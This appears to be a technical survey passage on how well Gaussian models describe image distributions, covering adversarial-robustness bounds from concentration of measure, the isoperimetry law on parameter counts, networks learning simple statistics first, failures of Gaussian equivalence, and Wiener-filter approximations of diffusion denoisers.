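*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate generator for each class, because a single smooth generator is a questionable model of ten separate classes. The researchers estimated how much each generator stretches small distances by sampling 2,000 points around each of 1,000 noise vectors. The estimates were about 8 to 10 for MNIST digits and 10 to 15 for ten ImageNet classes, compared with 27 for one GAN covering all the digits. These sampled values are probably too low.

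The isoperimetric inequality, applied to each generator separately, sets an upper limit on robust accuracy, the accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation. For the ImageNet classes, with 15% ordinary error and perturbations of length $\varepsilon=2$, the limit was 81.8%, and the best network Zhang and colleagues trained reached 49.1%. At $\varepsilon=3$, the limit was 80.0% and the best network reached 27.8%.

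They also searched for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. The networks came much closer to the limit under this restricted attack, especially on the ImageNet classes. Part of the improvement may be due to a weak attack, since searching through a generator is a hard optimization problem. Still, the improvement agrees with Fawzi and colleagues' finding that networks fail mostly on images the generator would not produce.

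### Estimating concentration from real images

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates concentration from a dataset without using a generator. It defines the concentration function $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ as the smallest probability that a set with initial probability at least $\alpha$ can have after it is enlarged by $\varepsilon$. A classifier with error rate $\alpha$ must therefore err on at least a fraction $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$ of the images when an attacker can change each one by up to $\varepsilon$. To estimate $h$, the method searches for a set that covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the images and gains as few others as possible when enlarged.

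Their method covers dense clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error set. For CIFAR-10, they let an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, the standard test. They found an error set that contained 14.2% of the images before the attack and 29.2% under it. The best adversarially trained network they compared it with got 12.7% of images wrong without an attack and 53.0% under attack. On MNIST, the gap under attack was small, 8.3% for the error set against 10.7% for the network, which suggested that the network was close to the limit.

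Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) contradicted that suggestion with a better search method in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched among half-spaces, which are optimal for many Gaussian distributions. They checked the method on 30,000 samples from a 784-dimensional standard Gaussian, where the correct answer for one setting was 84.13%. Their estimate was 84.18%, while every set the box method found expanded to include all the samples. The half-space method found a set that grew only from 1.25% to 1.75% on MNIST, with the same attack as before, and one that grew from 5.2% to 6.3% on CIFAR-10.

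Such a set corresponds to a strange classifier that errs only in a remote corner of the data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) shows this for two Gaussian clusters, where the best error set lies on the far side of one cluster, among the easiest points to classify. Real networks err on ambiguous images instead. Using labels from many people for each CIFAR-10 test image, Zhang and Evans required the error set to be about as ambiguous as the images that leading networks get wrong. For an ordinary error rate of 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on robustness from about 90% to about 82%.

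| CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8 brightness steps | Ordinary error | Estimated limit on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 70.8% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.9% | 81.9% |
| Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Zhang and Evans, ignoring labels | 8% | about 90% |
| Zhang and Evans, ambiguous errors only | 8% | about 82% |

Networks reached 47% robust accuracy in the 2019 comparison and 66% in the 2021 one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing robustness, lists 70.7% for a model from 2023. That model ranked fifth in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), so the current record is higher. Trained networks have reached the lowest limit in the table but remain well below the others.

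These searches are heuristic, so the "limit" they find is a lower bound on the robustness that concentration permits, and a better search can only raise it. Concentration accounts for about one percentage point of error under attack in the half-space estimate, while real networks lose tens of points. Ambiguous images account for somewhat more, but most of the observed fragility must come from how networks learn or from properties of the data that these estimates leave out.

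### What the estimates imply for the Gaussian-image model

Photographs could still be Lipschitz images of Gaussian noise. The model predicts fragility only at distances comparable to $L$, and $L$ cannot be small for photographs. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance of the images along any direction is at most $L^2$, so $L^2\ge\lambda_{\max}$.

On a scale from 0 to 1, pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the total variance is about 190. With an effective dimension of about 9, the leading direction has at least a ninth of that variance, so $L$ is at least 4.6. Mahloujifar and colleagues also tested perturbations of Euclidean length 0.49. If a set has 5.1% of the probability, the inequality's lower bound on its probability after expansion by that length is at most 6.4%. This calculation is enough to rule out concentration as the main cause of fragility at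 that scale.

A Gaussian surrogate with the same covariance as the photographs would concentrate just as little. Its least-expanding set is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to the leading principal direction, and the probability of this set would also grow from 5.1% to no more than 6.4%. With equal variances in all 3,072 directions, it would grow to about 63%. The measurements are therefore evidence against the equal-variance Gaussian but not against the surrogate.

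They also provide a lower bound on $L$. If a set grows from probability $\alpha$ to $\beta$ when enlarged by $\varepsilon$, rearranging the isoperimetric inequality for Lipschitz maps gives

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon}{F^{-1}(\beta)-F^{-1}(\alpha)}.$$

For CIFAR-10, the set that Mahloujifar and colleagues found grew from 5.14% to 5.83%, which implies that $L$ is at least about 8 for any single map. For MNIST, growth from 1.08% to 2.12% at a distance of 1.5 implies that $L$ is at least 5.6. Both values are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' estimates for trained generators, although those estimates are for ImageNet classes. Separate maps for each class could have smaller constants.

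Two random CIFAR-10 photographs are typically about 20 apart. With $L=8$, the general concentration bound gives no information about deviations below about 9, nearly half that distance. Raw photographs therefore concentrate weakly at best, and no measurement of this kind can show that they concentrate strongly, because an untested set might grow even more slowly. These tests also do not show whether Gaussian predictions work for a linear classifier, because that depends on the score along the trained direction, not on the slowest-growing set.

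### Isoperimetry and the number of parameters

Concentration also underlies an argument about why networks need so many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, say that a distribution in $d$ dimensions satisfies $c$-isoperimetry if every bounded $M$-Lipschitz function $f$ obeys

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cM^2}\Big).$$

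A standard Gaussian vector divided by $\sqrt d$, so that its length is about 1, satisfies this with $c=1$. The constant $c$ should stay bounded as $d$ grows.

Suppose $n$ training images have coin-flip labels of $+1$ and $-1$. An $M$-Lipschitz function that fits them must take both values often. Isoperimetry makes that hard, because the function is nearly constant: the images where it equals $+1$, or those where it equals $-1$, have probability of at most about $e^{-d/M^2}$. The chance that one given function fits all $n$ labels is then about $e^{-nd/M^2}$, ignoring constants. A model with $p$ parameters of moderate size can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/M^2$, or equivalently

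$$M\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The full theorem covers real labels with some noise, provided the model's training error is below the noise level. Fitting $n$ labels takes about $n$ parameters, but about $nd$ if the function must have bounded slope. The $nd$ bound is nearly the best possible, since a sum of $n$ smooth bumps, one per image, fits the labels with bounded slope using $n(d+1)$ parameters.

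For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150 and predict that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. They call the comparison highly speculative, and the predictions depend heavily on the choice of effective dimension.

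The theorem allows mixtures, so separate classes are not a problem. Unequal variances matter more. If we rescale photographs to total variance 1, a Gaussian with their covariance satisfies the inequality with $d/c=1/\lambda_{\max}$, which is at most 9. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the required number of parameters falls from about 150 million to at most 450,000. Hoeffding's inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the data, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on it only when $M<\sqrt{d/c}$, which here requires a slope below 3.

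If the data satisfy only a Poincaré inequality with a suitably small constant, Bubeck and Sellke expect the weaker law $M\gtrsim n\sqrt d/p$. A bounded slope then requires about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, or 1.7 million for MNIST at its full pixel dimension instead of 47 million. If the data violate both inequalities, the proof gives no such requirement, though robustness might still require large models for some other reason.

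### Data on small regions

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) start from the existence of robust classifiers, human vision among them. They use "concentration" to mean that a distribution puts most of its probability in a region of tiny volume, which is a different sense from the one in this section. They prove that if a classifier errs on at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs under perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, then at least one class has probability $1-\delta$ or more in a region whose volume is of order $e^{-d\varepsilon}$. This is because images safe from attack lie at least $\varepsilon$ inside the region where the classifier gives their label, and removing a layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all its volume. For a ball of radius 1 in $d=3{,}072$ dimensions with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fraction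 left is below $e^{-307}$.

A robust classifier exists if the classes occupy regions that are both small in volume and well separated. Small volume alone is not enough, since two classes could share the same small region. In one example, the inputs lie on a unit sphere. One class occupies a cap around a fixed point, with its distances from that point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other class fills the rest of the sphere. A plane that cuts off the cap separates the two classes. A perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the plane and, in high dimension, almost none of the second. Earlier impossibility theorems do not apply because they assume that no class is packed so densely.

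Small volume and concentration of measure can also occur together, as an example from Pal and colleagues shows. Each class fills a cube with sides from $-1$ to $1$, except that one coordinate, different for each class, is squeezed almost to zero. Pal and colleagues construct a classifier whose error under perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ is at most slightly more than $2\varepsilon$, in any dimension. Each class is also a Lipschitz image of Gaussian noise, with Lipschitz constant $L\approx0.8$, because applying $z\mapsto2F(z)-1$ to each coordinate, where $F$ is the standard normal distribution function, turns a Gaussian into a uniform distribution. In 3,072 dimensions, $L$ is small compared with the typical input length of 32, so the classes concentrate strongly, but the classifier still withstands perturbations of length 0.01 on about 98% of inputs.

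## Whether the match survives feature learning and more data

Most theorems that justify a Gaussian surrogate assume the features stay fixed during training and the number of samples grows in proportion to the dimension. A deep network trained on a large dataset violates both assumptions. Experiments on image networks suggest that a Gaussian model describes early training well but fails later. With enough data, the Gaussian model can also fail when the features are fixed and the inputs are exactly Gaussian.

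### Training on imitations of CIFAR-10

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained copies of a network from the same starting weights on CIFAR-10 and on several imitations of it, then tested every copy on real CIFAR-10 images. As long as a copy trained on an imitation is as accurate as the one trained on CIFAR-10, the information missing from the imitation has not yet made a difference. The table shows how long the accuracies matched for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network.

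| Imitation | How the team made it | Steps with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | One Gaussian per class | About 50 |
| WGAN images | One generative adversarial network per class | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m | A diffusion model, with labels from a trained classifier | About 2,000 |

Each step used 128 images, so the Gaussian mixture was good enough for the first 6,400 images, about an eighth of one pass through the training set. Training lasted 200 passes, or roughly 78,000 steps. The same order appeared in a two-layer fully connected network, the small convolutional network LeNet, the much deeper DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which has no convolutions.

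The gap at the end of training depended on the network. In the long run, the two-layer network did better on real images after training on the Gaussian mixture than after training on the WGAN images, so accurate means and covariances helped it more than roughly correct shapes. LeNet did better after training on the WGAN images. ResNet-18 reached about 92% accuracy when trained on real images. Its final accuracy was lower when trained on the Gaussian mixture, but the paper only plots that result and gives no figure. For CIFAR-5m, the paper cites an earlier measurement in which ResNet-18 reached 95% when trained on real images and 89% when trained on CIFAR-5m.

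The 50-step figure may slightly understate how well Gaussian models can match real data. The team sampled each colour channel from its own set of Gaussians, which apparently leaves out the correlations between colours. Those missing correlations could explain part of the early gap. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the deeper networks diverged from the Gaussian curve even earlier. But that dataset has only 500 training images per class, too few to estimate a large covariance matrix well.

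Networks seem to start with means and covariances even when their initial weights are not random, so the reason is probably not just that random weighted sums of pixels look Gaussian. Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned faster than a network with random initial weights, but its learning curve separated from those for the imitations in the same order.

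They also checked whether the Gaussian mixture failed because it had too few components. They merged the ten classes into two groups, roughly animals and vehicles, and compared a mixture of two Gaussians with a mixture of ten. LeNet trained on either mixture matched the accuracy of LeNet trained on real data for the same number of steps, though the ten Gaussians gave better final accuracy. When the match ended, the network trained on real data had apparently started to use higher-order statistics rather than finer clusters.

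The WGAN was a deliberate choice. Images from ordinary GANs looked convincing but had the wrong covariance and sometimes even the wrong mean.

### Why means come first

A single neuron shows why the statistics come in this order. Let its output be $\tanh(s)$, where $s=w\cdot x$ is the score, and train it with squared error on labels $y=\pm1$. On average, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

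$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\tanh s)\,(1-\tanh^2 s)\,x\big]=\mathbb{E}[yx]-\mathbb{E}[sx]-\mathbb{E}[ys^2x]+\tfrac43\,\mathbb{E}[s^3x]+\dots$$

Each factor of $s$ adds a factor of $x$, so the term with $s^k$ depends on moments of order $k+1$. While the scores are small, each term is smaller than the one before.

If the two classes are equally common, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is half the difference between the class means. The weights therefore first turn towards the line joining the two centres. The next term, $\mathbb{E}[sx]=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]w$, brings in the covariance. It balances the first when

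$$w\ \propto\ C^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-),$$

where $C$ is the average covariance within the classes and $\mu_\pm$ are their means. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to noisy directions.

In the dataset Refinetti and colleagues analyzed, each class is symmetric about its centre and has the same covariance, and the third-order moments add nothing new. The fourth-order moments add the fourth cumulant, which is their excess over those of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The Gaussian part leaves the weights at Fisher's solution, so only the cumulant can turn them further. The team calculated the first correction from this cumulant and found that it points towards the perfect classifier.

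For example, suppose one class fills a rectangle from $-2$ to 6 horizontally and from 0 to 2 vertically, and the other class is its reflection through the origin. A classifier that uses only the means misclassifies 19% of points. Fisher's discriminant misclassifies 1.6%, although the horizontal axis separates the classes perfectly. Refinetti and colleagues trained a neuron on a similar pair of rectangles, with extra coordinates of pure noise. The neuron stopped at Fisher's solution when trained on a matching Gaussian mixture, but went on to reach zero error when trained on the rectangles.

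The neuron's inputs are fixed and its decision boundary stays a straight line, so longer training can break the match with a Gaussian model even if the features never change. More data can also break the match. When the team trained the neuron on a fixed number of samples and stopped at the best moment, the rectangles and their Gaussian model gave the same accuracy for small samples but different accuracies for large ones.

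The expansion does not explain the deep networks, because it requires small scores and breaks down early when features change. In the CIFAR-10 curves, the network's accuracy on the WGAN and CIFAR-5m images keeps up with its accuracy on real photographs for many steps after it outgrows the Gaussian mixture. These images presumably differ from real photographs in their third- and fourth-order cumulants, so accuracy on them would fall behind sooner if the network used all of those cumulants. This suggests that the network uses only a small part of the higher-order structure at that stage.

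### Testing ordinary networks on altered images

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones throughout training. This shows more directly what an ordinary network relies on.

One test gave images of one class the mean and covariance of another. If class $A$ has mean $\mu_A$ and class $B$ has mean $\mu_B$, the edit is

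$$x\ \mapsto\ M(x-\mu_A)+\mu_B,$$

where the matrix $M$ gives the edited images the covariance of class $B$ while moving them as little as possible. A network that relies only on means and covariances should now assign the images to class $B$. One that recognizes the original objects should almost never do so. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, chose the new class for over 40% of edited images after about 1,000 steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. Later in training the figure fell, often below 10%.

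In another test, networks classified samples from a Gaussian fitted to each class. Their accuracy rose early in training and then fell. Accuracy on samples that kept only each pixel's distribution peaked earlier and lower. Early in training, some networks classified these independent-pixel samples more accurately than real images. The pattern held for a vision transformer and for another convolutional network trained with a different optimizer, and network size made little difference.

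The late fall does not prove that trained networks stop using means and covariances. Gaussian samples contain no edges or objects, and a network that has learned to rely on these may perform poorly on the samples even if it still uses the covariance on photographs. This objection applies less to the editing test. The step counts in the two papers also aren't comparable, because Belrose and colleagues used a different optimizer for most networks and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps.

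MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed little of the late fall, probably because samples with the right means and covariances already look realistic. Belrose and colleagues' artificial digits are clearly recognizable, while their artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes. But earlier, kernel predictions based on Gaussian data worked better for photographs than for digits. So a Gaussian with more recognizable samples does not necessarily predict a kernel's learning curve better.

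*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* argues that deep networks must be discovering correlations among more than two pixels, which helps explain why they do well on new images. The experiments support that view for photographs late in training, but they provide less evidence about which higher-order correlations matter.

### The order in which trained networks learn

A Gaussian model can still be useful after features start to change. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each on polynomials of the principal coordinates, with fresh samples at every step. They counted the steps needed to bring the squared error down to 0.1. Their formula for kernels on Gaussian data assigns each polynomial an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the training time was close to

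$$\text{time}\ \propto\ \lambda^{-1/2},$$

both for Gaussian inputs and for CIFAR-5m images. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Networks therefore learned the polynomials in the order that the formula predicts for kernels.

Training did change the features. In a separate check on Gaussian inputs, the first-layer weights grew along the coordinates that the target depended on. When the team rescaled the network so that its features barely changed, the time to learn a polynomial became proportional to $1/\lambda$, as kernel theory predicts. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller then takes 100 times as long to learn, compared with 10 times for the feature-learning network. The feature-learning network's exponent of 1/2 held across changes in depth, width, learning rate, batch size and input covariance, but pushing the network further into feature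 learning lowered it to about 0.4.

A toy calculation suggests where the square root comes from. Suppose the target is one eigenfunction $\varphi$, which the features contain with standard deviation $\sqrt\lambda$. A linear model predicts $w\sqrt\lambda\,\varphi$, and gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\sqrt\lambda\,\big(1-w\sqrt\lambda\big),$$

so the error shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$ and the time is about $1/\lambda$. If two layers learn together, the prediction is $ab\sqrt\lambda\,\varphi$, with one weight from each layer. While both weights are small and equal, each grows like $e^{\sqrt\lambda\,t}$, because each speeds up the other. The time is then about $1/\sqrt\lambda$, up to a logarithm. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows how learning in several layers can change the speed without changing the order.

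This experiment doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results. Its targets were single polynomials from the Gaussian theory's list, while the distinction between cats and dogs may depend on structure that no low-degree polynomial captures well. It also measured training time rather than the number of images a network needs. But it shows that the unequal variances of photographs still influence what a network learns first after its features begin to change.

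### How far the features have to move

Gaussian equivalence for random features relies on the first-layer weights having no special relationship to the target. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the features are $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ with unit vectors $w_j$, and the label depends on $u\cdot x$ for one unit vector $u$. The surrogate can treat the nonlinear parts of the features as independent noise because even the quadratic parts of two features have a correlation of only $(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$, which averages about 0.0003 for $d=3{,}072$.

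A gradient step on the first layer adds a multiple of roughly the same vector to every $w_j$, and that vector points partly towards $u$. After a few small steps, the overlap between $w_j$ and $u$ is still about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018, and the surrogate should remain accurate. If longer training raises the overlap to 0.5, the quadratic parts of two features have correlation $0.25^2\approx0.06$, even if their weights are otherwise unrelated. That is about 200 times larger than before. In a sum over thousands of features, the shared part grows much faster than the independent parts, so the score contains a visible multiple of $(u\cdot x)^2$, which is not Gaussian. The damage depends on how far the weights turn, so one very large step can do as much as many small ones.

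The effect on prediction accuracy again depends on the measure of error. For trained features of Fashion-MNIST, Loureiro and colleagues' Gaussian predictions were accurate for squared error but not for misclassification.

That experiment was also an easier test than those of Refinetti and colleagues, because it took the features from a network trained on real images and fitted a new linear readout. The covariance of those features already contains much of what the network learned. A Gaussian model of the *pixels* has to predict which features the network will learn, and in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment it stopped working when localized filters formed.

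### When the samples grow as the square of the dimension

The Gaussian surrogate can also fail for fixed random features, if there are enough features and enough data. An input with $d$ coordinates has $d(d+1)/2$ products of two coordinates, about 4.7 million for $d=3{,}072$. If the numbers of samples and features are proportional to $d$, a linear readout cannot separate these products, so the surrogate can treat them as noise and stay accurate. If both numbers grow as $d^2$, the readout can learn quadratic functions, so the surrogate has to describe the products correctly.

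Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, study this case. The usual surrogate replaces the products with Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance. Consider two targets for standard Gaussian inputs:

$$A=\frac{(u\cdot x)^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad B=\frac{(x_1^2-1)+\dots+(x_d^2-1)}{\sqrt{2d}} .$$

$A$ and $B$ are both quadratic, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the surrogate represents each as a standard Gaussian variable. This is accurate for $B$, because $B$ sums many independent terms, but wrong for $A$ in any dimension. $A$ is never below $-0.71$, and it is negative 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a Gaussian.

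By the fourth moment theorem, a polynomial of the type Wen and colleagues consider, with one fixed degree and variance 1, approaches a Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment approaches 3. The fourth moment is 15 for $A$ and $3+12/d$ for $B$.

After ridge regression on all the quadratic products, the score is approximately a multiple of the target plus independent Gaussian noise, so it is skewed like $A$. The failure comes from a label that depends on one direction and a learner with enough samples to find a nonlinear function of that direction. The shape of the data is not the cause, because the inputs here are exactly Gaussian.

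Wen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 50-dimensional inputs, 1,250 samples and ReLU features. They compared a label that depends on a single direction with a random polynomial of all the coordinates, chosen so that the surrogate makes the same predictions for both. They trained with squared loss or hinge loss, and measured either squared error or misclassification. The surrogate's predictions were correct for the random polynomial in all four combinations of training loss and test measure. For the single-direction label, they were correct only when both training and testing used squared error.

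This resembles the split between squared loss and other losses that Yaakoubi and colleagues found for non-Gaussian inputs in the proportional regime.

The repair is to leave the important direction alone and make everything else Gaussian. With $s=u\cdot x$, Wen and colleagues replace feature $j$ with

$$\mu_0+\mu_1(w_j\cdot u)\,s+\mu_2(w_j\cdot u)^2\,\frac{s^2-1}{\sqrt2}+g_j,$$

where the constants $\mu_k$ depend on the nonlinearity and the $g_j$ are correlated Gaussian variables independent of $s$. If the label depends on $r$ directions, the model keeps $r(r+1)/2$ quadratic terms, or 55 for ten directions. It remains simple enough to solve, and it predicts classifiers that the usual surrogate misses. For example, because the score contains $s^2$, a classifier can give the same answer at both ends of the $s$ axis, with two parallel boundaries in place of one.

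The proof assumes inputs with equal variance in every direction, a polynomial nonlinearity and a smooth training loss, so it does not cover the experiments with ReLU and hinge loss. The proof also requires the linear coefficient $\mu_1$ to shrink slowly as $d$ grows. If the samples and features grow as $d^3$ or faster, higher-degree terms need the same treatment.

It is hard to say where photographs fall on this scale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far fewer than the square of the pixel dimension ($3{,}072^2\approx9.4$ million) but more than the fourth power of an effective dimension of about 9. Kernels learn quadratic and cubic functions of the leading coordinates from datasets of this size. Karkada and colleagues' predictions worked at this size, but they measured squared error, for which Wen and colleagues also find that the surrogate works. A fair test of the Gaussian assumption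 about kernel features would be to predict misclassification rates or to train the kernel model with logistic loss.

### What is untested for language models

For text, the natural counterpart of a covariance is the frequency of pairs of tokens. If we write a passage as a list of one-hot vectors, its second moments are the probabilities that two given tokens appear at two given positions. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same relationship holds at every order. They also prove that if two text distributions have the same frequencies for all groups of up to $k$ tokens, their moments up to order $k$ also match after a model converts the tokens into vectors.

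They used this to test Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published snapshots from throughout training. They generated one kind of artificial text from the frequencies of single tokens and another in which each token depends only on the one before it. The models' loss on both kinds reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps and rose until about step 1,000, much as in the image experiments. Then it fell again. The larger models had apparently learned to infer the artificial text's statistics from the passage itself, an ability known as in-context learning. After step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model began to predict later tokens in the second kind of text better than earlier ones.

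This is good evidence that language models learn simple statistics early, but it doesn't test a full second-order model of text. The artificial text matches only the frequencies of adjacent pairs, because Belrose and colleagues would have needed too much memory to include pairs with a gap between them. When each token depends only on the previous one, correlations typically decay exponentially with distance, whereas in real text they decay much more slowly, as a power law. The artificial text therefore omits the pairs that reflect long-range dependence.

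Belrose and colleagues also did not train a language model on artificial text and test it on real text, as Refinetti and colleagues did with images. That experiment would show how much of a transformer's final performance comes from pair frequencies alone. It would have to include distant pairs and would be most informative for models well above 12 billion parameters, because in-context learning changed the results most in the larger models.

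The theory is further behind for transformers, because the theorems usually assume fixed features and independent samples, while a transformer learns its features and trains on long, dependent sequences. Its predictions also adapt to the text in its context while its weights stay the same. Nested rules like those in the random hierarchy model could matter more as the context grows, and pair frequencies do not determine these rules.

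## How much of an image distribution a single Gaussian reproduces

A diffusion model learns the distribution of a set of images without labels, so we can compare the model directly with a Gaussian. Its denoiser estimates the clean image from a noisy one. For Gaussian data, the best possible denoiser has a simple formula. If the images were Gaussian, a well-trained denoiser would follow that formula at every noise level.

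### The best denoiser for Gaussian data

Take one principal direction, in which the images have variance $\gamma$, and subtract the mean. The clean coordinate is $s$, and the denoiser sees $y=s+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. If it estimates $s$ by $cy$, the mean squared error is

$$(1-c)^2\gamma+c^2\sigma^2,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad c=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\sigma^2}.$$

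With this $c$, the remaining error $s-cy$ is uncorrelated with $y$. For Gaussian data it is then also independent of $y$, so no other function of $y$ can do better. The principal coordinates of a Gaussian are independent too, so the best denoiser treats each one separately:

$$D(x,\sigma)=\mu+\sum_k\frac{\gamma_k}{\gamma_k+\sigma^2}\,\big[u_k\cdot(x-\mu)\big]\,u_k,$$

where the $u_k$ are the principal directions. This is the Wiener filter, which engineers have used since the 1940s. At $\sigma^2=9$, it keeps 92% of the centred signal in a direction of variance 100, but only 10% in a direction of variance 1.

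The calculation of $c$ uses only variances, so the Wiener filter is the best *linear* denoiser for any dataset. A network can beat it only if the network is nonlinear and the data are not Gaussian.

### Why layout comes before detail

The diffusion models in most of these comparisons start from noise with a standard deviation of 80, on a scale where pixel values run from $-1$ to 1. The sampler then lowers $\sigma$ step by step and moves the image towards the denoiser's current estimate. Wang and Vastola (2023), in *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application*, solved this process exactly for the Gaussian denoiser. Without randomness in the steps, a centred coordinate $c$ with variance $\gamma$ follows

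$$\frac{dc}{d\sigma}=\frac{\sigma\,c}{\gamma+\sigma^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c(\sigma)=c(80)\sqrt{\frac{\gamma+\sigma^2}{\gamma+80^2}} .$$

At $\sigma=0$, the coordinate's standard deviation is almost exactly $\sqrt\gamma$. The whole process therefore draws a sample from the Gaussian surrogate, but more slowly than sampling it directly.

During sampling, at noise level $\sigma$, the denoiser's estimate of a coordinate with variance $\gamma$ is a fraction $\sqrt{\gamma/(\gamma+\sigma^2)}$ of its final value. At $\sigma=3$, this fraction is 96% for variance 100 and 32% for variance 1. In photographs, the directions of largest variance are broad areas of light and colour, so the layout appears before the details. Trained models behave the same way. Changing the noise early in sampling alters the picture's layout, while changing it late alters the texture.

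### Where trained networks leave the formula

Wang and Vastola compared the formula with networks trained on CIFAR-10, 70,000 portraits (FFHQ) and about 16,000 animal faces (AFHQ). They extended the work in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024). One test used the correction $D(x,\sigma)-x$, the change the denoiser makes to its input. Dividing this correction by $\sigma^2$ gives the score function. At noise levels above about 1.08, the Gaussian formula explained over 99% of the network's squared correction on all three datasets.

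That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the correction just removes noise. Most of the variance in CIFAR-10 lies in a few hundred directions, so if the Gaussian formula is right at $\sigma=1.08$, a denoiser that always returned the average image would explain at least 92%. The test also becomes easier as the noise grows. The correction is typically about $\sigma$ per pixel value, so at $\sigma=10$ an unexplained 1% would allow a typical error of 1, which is half the range from black to white. Wang and Vastola also used pure noise as input in this test, not noisy photographs.

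Comparing the images throughout sampling is a stricter test, because small errors can add up. When started from the same noise, the images produced by the formula and the network stayed within a mean squared difference of 0.01, or about 0.1 per pixel value, until $\sigma$ fell to about 1.92 for CIFAR-10 (after about 9 of 18 steps) and about 4.37 for the two face datasets (after about 17 of 40).

Some agreement is inevitable, because enough added noise makes any bounded dataset look Gaussian. Wang and Vastola show this by expanding the exact denoiser for a finite set of images in powers of $1/\sigma$; the leading terms contain only the mean and covariance. The argument holds even for a dataset of two images, but only when $\sigma$ is much larger than the square root of the total variance, which is about 28 for CIFAR-10. It therefore doesn't explain the agreement for $\sigma$ between 2 and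 28, which Wang and Vastola suggest depends on properties such as smoothness and a small number of important directions.

The exact denoiser for the training set minimizes the training loss. Its output is a weighted average of the training images, and a sampler that uses it can only reproduce those images. Its sampling path diverged from the network's once $\sigma$ fell below about 15, earlier than the Gaussian path did, and ended much further away. In this respect, the networks resembled a Gaussian model more than the exact denoiser.

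### Skipping the first steps

If the formula predicts the early path, a sampler can jump to an intermediate noise level without running the network. The table shows some of Wang and Vastola's results. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of a trained network's features on generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Dataset | Network evaluations | Jump to noise level | FID |
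|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35 | No jump | 1.958 |
| | 25 | 12.9 | 1.934 |
| | 21 | 5.3 | 2.123 |
| Animal faces | 79 | No jump | 2.043 |
| | 59 | 16.8 | 2.026 |
| | 51 | 8.0 | 2.359 |
| Portraits | 79 | No jump | 2.464 |
| | 67 | 32.7 | 2.561 |
| | 55 | 11.7 | 2.841 |

The reported saving is 15–30% of evaluations, with an increase of less than 3% in FID. This fits CIFAR-10 and the animal faces, where saving 25–29% slightly improved the FID, but not the portraits, where even saving 15% raised it by 4%.

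The jumps that don't reduce image quality end before much of the image has formed. At $\sigma=12.9$, the denoiser's estimate has reached between 58% and 78% of its final size along the leading direction of CIFAR-10, and a smaller share along every other direction. The speed-up is useful, but it is therefore weak evidence about the finished images.

The formula can also help with training. In 2023, Wang and Vastola proposed building it into the network, which would then have to learn only the nonlinear remainder. *Beyond the Estimate* (2026) similarly uses the Wiener estimate as a starting point for training image generators that work directly on pixels.

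### Nearly linear denoisers

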